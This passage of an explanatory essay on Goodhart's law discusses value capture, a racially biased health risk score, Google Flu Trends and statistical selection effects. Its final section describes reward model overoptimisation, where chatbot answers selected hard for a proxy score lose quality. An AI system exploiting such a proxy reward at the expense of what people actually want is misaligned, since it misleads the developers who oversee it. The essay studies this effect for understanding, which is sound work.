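Stopping in time also requires somebody who still cares about what the measure leaves out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that people can lose this concern. Nguyen calls this *value capture*, which Neth describes as replacing complex values with simplified metrics that distort them. A reader's comment below Davies's post applies the idea to grades. A grade is much easier to pass between institutions than a detailed account of a student's work, so people who have to compare students may stop caring about the detailed account.

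Value capture differs from responding to an incentive. A teacher who coaches for a bonus may still think that learning matters more, and would presumably stop if the bonus ended. Under value capture, the teacher would keep coaching without a bonus, believing that good teaching means raising scores. Kentucky's teachers evidently did not believe this in 1996, since they told researchers that much of the improvement was not learning.

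Value capture also seems to be a different failure from Goodhart's law, though the two can easily occur together. Goodhart's law concerns the connection between a measure and a goal, while value capture changes the goal. A student could come to care only about grades even if grades remained a perfectly good guide to learning. If value capture happens to the officials in charge, nothing has gone wrong by their own standards. In Neth's example, they would be pleased to see *x* rise from 3 to 4.25, while a parent who still cared about *y* would see the total fall.

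In 1951, Lindquist warned that the correlation would weaken and that whatever a widely used test measured would tend to become "the real objective of instruction". Lower stakes or a less predictable test might restore the correlation, but neither would by itself make an official want what the test leaves out. An official who wanted only the score would have no reason to pay for a second test.

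## A health risk score and a flu tracker, which failed without being gamed

A commercial formula ranked hospital patients by health risk, and Google estimated flu from searches such as "cough". Both measures failed badly, and people often cite them as examples of Goodhart's law. Unlike the American teachers, who knew which number they had to raise, most of the patients probably didn't know they had a score, and the people searching didn't know they were contributing to an estimate of flu.

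### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to decide who needs one most. By industry estimates, such tools rank about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used tool and found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients.

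The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict what their care will cost the following year. The data include age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The health system in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest need, and the measure was predicted cost.

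Obermeyer and colleagues had scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could check how sick people with the same score turned out to be. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed a similar gap, so the difference does not just reflect how doctors record diagnoses.

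As a prediction of cost, the score was nearly unbiased. If *R* is the score and E[...] is an average, then roughly

E[cost | *R*, Black] = E[cost | *R*, white]

but

E[illness | *R*, Black] > E[illness | *R*, white].

In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the two groups can have similar costs even when the Black patients are sicker. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, discrimination, and distrust of doctors.

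Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000. Software that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score, even though the Black patient is sicker, so making the prediction more accurate would not help.

### Predicting illness instead

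Obermeyer and colleagues simulated closing the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients above that cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real score probably could not achieve this. The simulation relied on how sick patients turned out to be, which nobody knows in advance. It also added only Black patients, although the score must have missed some very sick white patients too.

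A second experiment better shows what a hospital could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the quantity they predicted. The table shows who ranked in the top 3% under each model. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
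|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model still found many of the expensive ones.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the software to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

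The new measure relies on recorded diagnoses, so people who seldom see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. Clinics could also game it by recording more diagnoses to get their patients into the programme.

### Whether acting on a score is enough

On the narrow reading, the health score is a case of mismeasurement, much like the ministry's use of ring sales to place a maternity ward. Researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, and no patient had tried to raise a score. The programme is unlikely to have created the gap, because enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the sample. Obermeyer and colleagues also ruled out a large effect of the programme on their health measures.

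On the broad reading, choosing patients by their scores is already a form of pressure, and the result fell short of the goal. Low spending on Black patients had been a sign that they were getting too little care, but once a health system used cost to rank patients, it became a reason to give them less help. It seems reasonable to want a law about measures to cover this.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) give the broad reading more support in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They study *label bias*, which arises when software learns to predict a quantity that differs systematically from the one that matters. They trained two models to predict future cost, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the real one. One model used 150 pieces of information, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128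 that described current health.

At every programme size tested, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, even though more information normally improves a prediction. It also selected more Black patients for the programme. Past spending partly reflects how easily a patient can get care, so including it helps a model predict future spending but makes its predictions a worse guide to need.

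Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for when this happens. In a simple case, leaving out a piece of information improves the estimate of the goal if, among otherwise similar people, that information goes with a higher value of the proxy and a lower value of the goal, or the reverse. For example, people in heavily policed areas may be arrested more often for the same behaviour. If two people have equally long arrest records, the one from the heavily policed area has then probably committed fewer crimes, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. In that case, including the area in a model improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

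So a developer who works harder at predicting cost can produce a score that is worse at finding need. This resembles what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong form of the law, in which extra optimisation does harm. But the evidence from the health data has some weaknesses. The larger model used each patient's race, which the commercial software did not, and the comparison removed 22 inputs at once, so it cannot show which of them made the score worse at finding need.

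The goal of these programmes is also in some doubt. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that they exist partly to save money, and if that were the only aim, expected cost would be a fairly sensible measure. But they argue that the programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, so it would be better to predict avoidable cost or illness.

On balance, "mismeasurement" seems the more useful description, because it suggests changing the predicted quantity, and that change removed most of the bias.

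### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but their figures typically arrive about two weeks late. Google Flu Trends estimated the current share from people's searches. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In the 2011–12 season, it overshot by more than 50%. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures and the time of year would have had an average error about a third smaller.

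Lazer and colleagues describe two problems. The first is *overfitting*, in which a model matches chance patterns in the data used to build it and so predicts new data badly. Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. Suppose a flu figure goes up or down each week for 20 weeks. A term whose popularity moves at random has about one chance in a million of matching every movement, so about 48 of 50 million such terms would match perfectly. Each of those would have only an even chance of matching the movement in week 21.

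Many real search terms peak every winter, which makes false matches even easier to find than if the terms moved at random. The engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. Lazer and colleagues call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector", and it completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

Google updated the tracker in 2009, and the long run of overestimates came later. The more likely problem here is *drift*, in which a relationship that once held changes over time, in this case for reasons unrelated to anyone's use of the measure. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Someone who would once have searched only for "fever" might then go on to search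 for flu treatments, which would raise the tracker's estimate even though nobody else had fallen ill.

Lazer and colleagues use the term "blue team" dynamics for changes like these, which the company's own engineers make for business reasons. "Red team" dynamics are attempts by outsiders to manipulate the data, as when political campaigns try to make a candidate look popular on Twitter. Lazer and colleagues found no sign that outsiders had manipulated the flu tracker.

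Many people blamed the errors on news coverage, which can make healthy people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues reply that a panic during one season cannot explain more than two years of overestimates, and that the same model had held up during earlier flu scares. Their explanation is plausible but not proven. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the tracker's errors. But Google never published the 45 search terms it used, so outsiders could not rerun the model to see which terms caused the errors.

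The drift does not count as Goodhart's law on either reading. Google changed its search pages to serve its users and sell advertising, and would presumably have done so if the flu tracker had never existed. The Bank of England's 1971 reform broke the equation for M3 in a similar way, though the Bank did have M3 in mind. The overfitting is harder to classify. Nobody was using the tracker to guide decisions, but choosing the best-fitting terms out of 50 million is a form of selection on an imperfect measure, so it could count on the broad reading.

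A drifting measure needs frequent recalibration. If the tracker overestimated flu one week, it usually did so again the next. When Lazer and colleagues combined the tracker with older CDC figures and corrected it for its recent errors, the average error fell by about half. Google made some changes in October 2013, but "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick", a follow-up paper on the next flu season, suggested that the tracker still had problems.

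### A before-and-after test

Mismeasurement, drift and Goodhart's law on the narrow reading can all leave the same gap between a measure and its goal. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare the measure with the goal before and after people start using the measure, and in places that use it and places that don't.

Suppose some hospitals adopt a cost score and others do not. Researchers calculate predicted costs for patients at both, and record how many more chronic conditions Black patients have than white patients with the same prediction. These invented results show what each explanation would lead one to expect:

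| Explanation | Hospitals that adopt the score | Hospitals that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | 1.0 before, 1.0 after | 1.0 before, 1.0 after |
| Drift | 0.2 before, 1.0 after | 0.2 before, 1.0 after |
| Goodhart's law, narrow reading | 0.2 before, 1.0 after | 0.2 before, 0.2 after |

The case in the last row could happen without any gaming. If patients whom the programme turned away stopped seeing doctors, their costs would fall while their health got worse. Next year's score would then understate their needs even more, because it uses past costs.

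The real evidence covers only part of this table. The difference in spending long predated the study, which supports the first row. But Obermeyer and colleagues studied patients at a single institution that already used the score, so they cannot show whether the gap was smaller elsewhere. Mismeasurement probably explains most of the gap, and using the score may have added to it.

The test has limits even with complete data. Hospitals that choose to adopt a score may differ from the rest in other ways, and billing habits can spread from one group to the other. The test also requires an independent measure of the goal, such as Kentucky's second reading test. Without one, success could look like failure, because using a correlation to control inflation well also weakens that correlation.

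### Construct validity

The health score lacked what psychologists call *construct validity*, which means that a measure captures the thing it is meant to capture (the construct). Predicted cost was a valid measure of future spending but a poor measure of need. Even a very precise measure can lack construct validity, so researchers have to collect evidence of validity separately, for example by checking a score against theory and against other signs of the same thing.

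Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* that poor validity is connected to Goodhart's law, even though it looks like the law's opposite because it can exist before anyone uses the measure. In their view, evidence of validity is itself a proxy for the real goal of measuring something nobody can observe directly. When researchers treat test scores as targets, they pay less attention to whether those scores still reflect the construct.

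They call one result "proxy pruning". Researchers are supposed to draw on many kinds of evidence for validity, but some kinds are easier to report and check than others. Statistics about how people answer a test are easy to publish. Researchers tend to leave out the work of deciding what "well-being" means, and what a measure of it should therefore correlate with, because that work is slow and open to dispute.

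Higgins and colleagues' main example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which uses 36 questions to measure how well people judge what others are thinking or feeling. Researchers almost always add the answers into one total and often compare totals between populations. Higgins and colleagues cite studies in which the questions do not seem to measure a single ability, and in which the relationships among the questions differ between ethnic and language groups in the same country. A review of many samples found that in half of them, the answers were less consistent with one another than psychologists normally require.

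If Higgins and colleagues are right, pressure at an earlier stage can produce a bad measure. A clinic that uses a poorly validated test has a mismeasurement problem, but the test may be poor because researchers were responding to what journals would accept. This is plausible, though the article does not establish it. It shows that many researchers neglect validity, but does not compare periods or fields with more and less pressure. Convenience or lack of training could also explain the neglect.

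The same argument may apply to the health score. Obermeyer and colleagues mention a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, which judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A company hoping to do well in such comparisons had good reason to improve its cost predictions and little reason to ask whether they reflected illness. Although the score was a poor measure for the hospital from the start, its developers may have treated accuracy on cost as a target in place of usefulness. It is unclear whether that accuracy was ever a good guide to usefulness, so even this may not satisfy the narrow reading.

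The idea can be stretched too far, because almost anyone who designs a measure is under some kind of pressure. Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failures in practice*, think the idea of proxy failure can sharpen research, but only if it doesn't hide the other harm that proxies do. The health score did such harm, because it disadvantaged Black patients whether or not anybody's behaviour had made it less accurate.

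### Risk scores since 2019

Government Technology reports that New York's regulators wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group about its product Impact Pro on 25 October 2019, the day the study was published. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). By then, Obermeyer and colleagues had begun working with the manufacturer, without pay, on a better version for a future release.

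Federal rules followed in 2024. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids the health organisations it covers from discriminating through such tools and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability".

That second duty is poorly suited to the 2019 problem. The score did not use race, and its bias came from predicting cost, which was a bad measure of need. It did use age and sex, so a hospital might have had to review it anyway, but checking for those inputs would not reveal the flaw. The general ban on discrimination would be more relevant, provided somebody compared the scores with patients' health.

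Enforcement also looks uncertain. Before the duty took effect in May 2025, the American College of Radiology noted that policy priorities were changing and that several online compliance guides had disappeared. A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, though the federal health department says the rule's core protections remain (HHS, 2026). In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect unequal treatment, while federal requirements are narrowing.

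A growing number of medical specialties have stopped using tools that adjust for race, as KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes. This may be right for those tools, but it would not have helped with the health risk score, which did not adjust for race.

Checking the predicted quantity has become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses the health-cost case to test AEquity, a method meant to detect a biased label and help developers choose a fairer one. The test used only 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available. A hospital could run a check of that size before buying a score, as long as its records contain some measure of health to compare with cost.

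## Choosing the highest scorers, where chance alone opens a gap

An employer who hires the top scorers on a test can expect them to be less able than their scores indicate, because part of each high score is usually luck. This happens even if nobody cheats, the test does not underrate any group in the way the health risk score did, and being hired does not change anyone's ability.

This is the regressional type of Goodhart effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant model as

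*M* = *G* + noise

where *G* is ability, *M* is the score and the noise is luck, such as a few good guesses. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of their four types and say that it "cannot be avoided" as long as the measure is inexact.

### How big the gap gets

Suppose that ability and luck are unrelated, and that each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, so

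E[*G* | *M*] = *M*/2.

An applicant who scores 2 has an expected ability of 1, so the score is 1 too high. An applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2, so the score is 2 too high. The gap grows with the score, but the applicant who scored 4 is still the better hire.

The table shows what happens as the employer becomes stricter. The top 2.3% are the applicants who score more than two standard deviations above the average.

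| Applicants hired | Average score | Average ability | Correlation of score and ability within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 2.3% | 3.36 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

An employer who could see ability directly and hired the ablest 2.3% would get an average ability of 2.37, compared with 1.68 using the test. The test therefore achieves about 71% of the average ability possible with perfect information, however selective the employer is. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes this kind of proxy as inefficient but not doomed. The employer can also correct the overestimate exactly by halving every score, which leaves the ranking of applicants unchanged.

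Choosing basketball players by height is a slightly different case, though people often use it to illustrate the same type. Height is one cause of ability, alongside speed, skill and much else, rather than a measure of ability plus luck. A recruiter who credits tall players only with the advantage height gives will not be disappointed on average, but the tallest candidate will seldom be the best. A noisy test makes an employer overestimate the people it picks and miss some better ones, whereas choosing by height may cause only the second error.

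### Why both sides can cite the same numbers

The last column of the table looks like an example of Goodhart's law. The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 among all applicants but only 0.32 among the top 2.3%. A fall of more than half could well count as the collapse that Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires.

However, the slope is one half in every row, so each extra point of score still adds half a point of expected ability. The ability of people with the same score also varies as much as before, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The correlation falls because the people hired all have similar scores. The standard deviation of scores is 1.41 among all applicants and 0.48 among the top 2.3%, so differences in score explain less of the variation in ability. If the employer had worked out the halving rule from all the applicants, the rule would predict a top scorer's ability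 as accurately as anyone else's.

As with the Phillips curve, a relationship can look weak in the available records and still be worth relying on. Suppose the employer compares scores with job performance a year later. It has records only for the people it hired, so it finds a correlation of 0.32. If it wrongly concludes that the test has stopped working and starts hiring at random, the average ability of new employees falls from 1.68 to 0.

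One critic of Garrabrant's original list of types argued, on similar grounds, that the regressional type isn't Goodhart's law. The measure was imperfect before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range. The type therefore doesn't fit the popular wording, in which a measure stops being good, or Goodhart's own, in which a regularity collapses. The critic thought that if the type means only that people can't perfectly optimise what they can't perfectly measure, it is too obvious to need a law.

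The critic suggested two ways to redefine the law. The first definition, that attempts to optimise a goal through an imperfect but correlated proxy will often fail, would include the regressional type. The second would exclude it by covering only failures that go beyond the obvious error expected from an imperfect correlation. The critic preferred the second, because Goodhart's name suggests that something has gone wrong unexpectedly.

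Manheim replied that much of his later work either admitted these points or addressed them. He said his paper with Garrabrant had drawn a clearer connection to the idea that "tails come apart", meaning that people who are best on one measure are seldom best on another, even if the two are closely related. This doesn't really answer the objection, since it doesn't explain why a relationship that predicts as well as ever should count as having collapsed.

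The critic seems right on the narrow reading. The wider of the two definitions is close to the broad reading, under which the employer's shortfall clearly counts. The word "obvious" is a problem in the definition the critic preferred. The critic admitted that many people are surprised when the highest scorers on a measure aren't the best at what it is meant to measure, so the same shortfall could be Goodhart's law for one employer and not for another who knows more statistics.

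### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call a similar gap the *optimizer's curse*, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. In their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, someone chooses among three options that are all worth 0. The estimate of each option is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person who picks it can expect to be disappointed by that much.

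When the options differ in value, the optimizer's curse is larger than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reported an error in their simulation. If the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. If they are 3 apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chance rises to 98%.

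The disappointment is greatest when the three options are equally good and the choice makes no difference, so a large gap between estimate and result is poor evidence that someone chose badly. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. It also supports a reader's view that the mathematics resembles that of the *winner's curse*, in which the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

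The decision itself can go wrong if some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about a term coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good options is usually about $12, but at least one bad option will have a higher estimate about 90% of the time. Always picking the highest estimate therefore loses about $17 on average, while picking at random loses only $5.

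In this example nobody games the measure, the noise is normally distributed and every estimate is right on average, yet choosing by the estimates gives worse results than ignoring them. Smith and Winkler correct for this by shrinking each estimate toward the average according to how noisy it is. Suppose experience shows that the true values of options like these vary around $0 with a standard deviation of $20. An estimate of $12 from the reliable group should then shrink by about 1%, to $11.90, while an estimate of $100 from the noisy group should shrink to about $3.80. The correction reverses the choice here, whereas it changed no decisions in the employer's case because every score there was equally noisy.

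The correction is only as accurate as the figures it uses. *Goodhart's Curse* points out that someone who searches through a very large number of options will tend to find the ones for which those figures are wrong.

### When extreme scores belong to a different world

Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, would have struggled to play. He grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and had little feeling in his legs and feet. If a recruiter had chosen him for his height, the poor result would not have been due to chance, as the employer's was. It would have been an example of the extremal type, in which pressure leads to cases so unusual that the relationship seen among ordinary cases no longer holds.

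Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal type into two forms. In *model insufficiency*, the relationship is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version of it that is accurate only in the range they have seen. Suppose a man's ability is

*h* − *h*²/40

where *h* is his height in inches above an average of 5 feet 9. Ability is then 1.9 for a man 2 inches above average and 3.6 for one 4 inches above, so a recruiter who has seen only men in this range will think that each inch adds about 0.9. Wadlow was 38 inches above average, so the recruiter would expect an ability of about 34. The formula gives 1.9, the same as for the man who is 2 inches above average.

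In a *change in regime*, the relationship changes past some point. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the damage at the highest readings will be worse than the lower readings suggest. Wadlow's case probably belongs here, because an illness caused his height. Better data on healthy tall men would have corrected the recruiter's formula but would not have shown what the illness did to his legs.

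The option with the highest score can do badly on the goal even when the measure and the goal correlate well across all the options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang generated 100,000 versions of a simulated recommendation algorithm and scored each with a measure that misjudged how far past recommendations would change a user's preferences. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest score achieved 986 on the goal, less than 2% of the best version's 56,539.

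Unlike in the employer's test, ordinary cases no longer show how much to mark down the extreme ones. The employer could learn from average applicants to halve scores, then safely apply that rule to the top scorers. A recruiter should be wary of candidates far taller than any player whose performance is on record.

### When the luck is sometimes enormous

Stricter selection can also stop working without any change of regime if luck is occasionally enormous. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm's skill was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its performance was its skill plus a random amount of luck that never changed. In every period, the worst-performing 10% of firms failed and new ones replaced them.

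When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms among the survivors kept rising. When luck followed a distribution with much longer tails, the share rose at first and then fell back to about 50%, where it had started, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

The reason is easiest to see by asking how likely a firm is to be skilled, given its performance. These figures follow from the two distributions that Denrell and colleagues used:

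| Performance | Chance of being skilled, bell-curve luck | Chance of being skilled, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | 72% |
| 4 | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 55% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | just over 50% |

A skilled firm, with its one point of skill, needs luck of 3 to perform at 4, while an unskilled firm needs luck of 4. If luck follows a bell curve, luck of 4 is so much rarer than luck of 3 that a firm performing at 4 is almost certainly skilled. If luck has long tails, luck of 100 is hardly rarer than luck of 99, so a performance of 100 is almost no evidence of skill.

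*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the same contrast for cases where skill can take any value. On a bell curve, each extra step away from the average is much less likely than the one before. Of the people who are at least 4 standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above. A very high total is therefore most likely to come from a fair amount of both skill and luck. With long tails, it is most likely to come from a huge amount of one and an ordinary amount of the other. If luck has the longer tail, the huge amount will nearly always be luck.

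Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for a goal and noise that are independent of each other. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the noise has a slightly stronger form of this property, and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail than the noise. Then, as the threshold rises,

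E[*G* | *M* ≥ threshold] → E[*G*]

so very strict selection ends up no better than choosing at random. If the tail of the noise instead shrinks faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does, stricter selection raises the expected goal without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze the case where the noise is exactly exponential and ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the noise averages 0.2, an employer who hires the top 20% of scorers gets an average ability of about 0.81, and so does one who hires only the top 1%, so the extra strictness neither raises nor lowers the quality of the people hired.

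Under heavier noise that follows a power law, the goal rises with stricter selection and then falls back to where it started. Among people who pass a high threshold, those with low ability can have higher average scores than those with high ability. For one such distribution with a pass mark of 4, the average score among those who pass is about 6.7 for people with an ability of 0 and 6 for people with an ability of 1. The less able people needed more luck to reach 4, and under power-law noise, people who needed more luck tend to overshoot by more.

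Even a very accurate measure can have this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed noise is that choosing fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the goal and the measure have a correlation of 0.99. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

If luck doesn't last, measuring again is a fairly simple remedy. When Denrell and colleagues gave each firm new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with the long-tailed distribution, because no firm could survive for long on one stroke of luck. An employer could get the same benefit by giving high scorers a second, independent test. Checking a firm's profits again would help less if they still came from the same lucky contract.

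All these results except the recommendation example assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on the goal. A review published below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls this assumption implausible for most applications, because people usually worry about a proxy that works in familiar situations and misleads in unfamiliar ones. Wadlow's case fits that description better than the firms do. The objection is a fair one to applying the theorems widely, but it doesn't make strict selection any safer, because errors that depend on the goal can do more harm than independent ones.

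### Benign, weak and strong

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and sort the possible outcomes into four types. They define these types by what happens in the limit as the threshold for *M* rises.

| Outcome | Correlation of *G* and *M* above the threshold | Average *G* above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises towards its maximum |
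| Benign | Falls towards zero | Rises towards its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls towards its minimum |

The employer's bell-curve test is benign because the average ability of the people hired keeps rising as the employer becomes stricter, even though the correlation keeps falling. The exponential example is weak because average ability never rises above 0.81.

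The strong outcome can occur among fund managers whose skill is never below 0 and averages 1, if the least skilled take the biggest risks. The highest returns will then come mostly from bad managers who were lucky. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's model of this kind, with one choice of constants, managers who score above 20 have an average skill of about 0.0025, so an investor would do far better to choose at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the damage can be unlimited if the goal has no minimum, even when the measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal.

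The two papers define the weak and strong forms of the law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's 2024 definitions depend on the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers, which is near zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form. The power-law example, in which the goal falls back to its starting average, is therefore strong by the 2024 definition, but only weak by the 2025 one because the average does not fall to its minimum. The bell-curve test is "very weak" by the 2024 definitions and benign by the 2025 ones.

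On the broad reading, the benign, weak and strong outcomes are all Goodhart's law, because in each an imperfect measure leads to a worse result than was possible. It would even include some cases that Majka and El-Mhamdi label "no Goodhart", because the people chosen at any particular threshold may still not be the best available.

The narrow reading, applied strictly, excludes all four, because the relationship between *G* and *M* is fixed before anyone selects and selection does not change it. Even the fund managers were bad before the investor looked at their returns. The extremal type comes closer to qualifying, because the recruiter relied on a pattern that held among ordinary players, and it failed only because the recruiter applied it to more extreme heights. This counts if "the relationship" means the pattern the recruiter had seen, but not if it means the one that holds for people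 of every height. It seems best to call this type borderline.

Neither reading separates the benign outcome from the strong one, since the broad reading includes both and the narrow reading excludes both, yet the two outcomes call for different decisions. An employer facing the benign outcome should keep hiring the highest scorers, while an investor facing the strong one should avoid the highest scorers altogether. An employer facing the weak outcome should stop getting stricter once the extra testing costs more than it brings in.

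It can be hard to tell which of these situations applies. At a performance of 1.5, the two kinds of luck in Denrell and colleagues' model give almost the same chance that a firm is skilled, so records of ordinary firms would hardly distinguish them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that for AI systems the strong outcome is plausibly the default. An employer can more easily find out, by hiring a few people from just below the top as well as from the very top and comparing how they do. If those with the highest scores do no better, the employer has probably been selecting too strictly.

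## AI systems trained and graded on imperfect scores

Because a computer can write and score thousands of answers to one question, AI researchers can check far more thoroughly than an employer can whether stricter selection still helps. They have used this to study whether a Goodhart effect can occur when no person or system intends to raise the score. They have also rebuilt well-known tests from scratch, which is one of the better ways to find out whether becoming a target distorted a measure.

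### Reward models

Developers train chatbots partly on the choices of people who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. People cannot compare every answer a chatbot writes during training, so developers train a second program, a *reward model*, to predict people's choices and score each answer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce more high-scoring answers. The reward model's score is the measure of the developers' goal, which is answers that people would prefer.

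Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the goal as a system is optimized harder for such a score. Measuring this with human judgements would have required a huge number of them, so they used a large, fixed reward model, the "gold" standard, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the imperfect measures, on its preferences between about 100,000 pairs of answers. They could then score any answer on both the measure and the goal.

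The simplest kind of pressure they applied is *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the experimenter keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. As *n* grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that it followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *R* is the average gold score of the chosen answers, with the model's ordinary answers averaging zero. The distance *d* says how different the chosen answers are, as a group, from ordinary ones. For best-of-n it depends only on *n*:

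*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The constant *α* reflects how much selection helps at first, and *β* how quickly the benefit wears off. The slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, to take invented values, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score of the chosen answer |
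|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, someone choosing from about 24 million answers would do no better than someone who took the first.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, then found that it still predicted well up to 60,000. Reward models were more robust to optimization when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they were hardly better than chance.

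### Overoptimisation without intent

In best-of-n selection, the model that writes the answers never receives their scores and does not change. The selection step only picks the answer with the highest score. Neither could be gaming the measure, but the gold score still fell when selection became strict enough, so a Goodhart effect does not need an optimiser with intentions.

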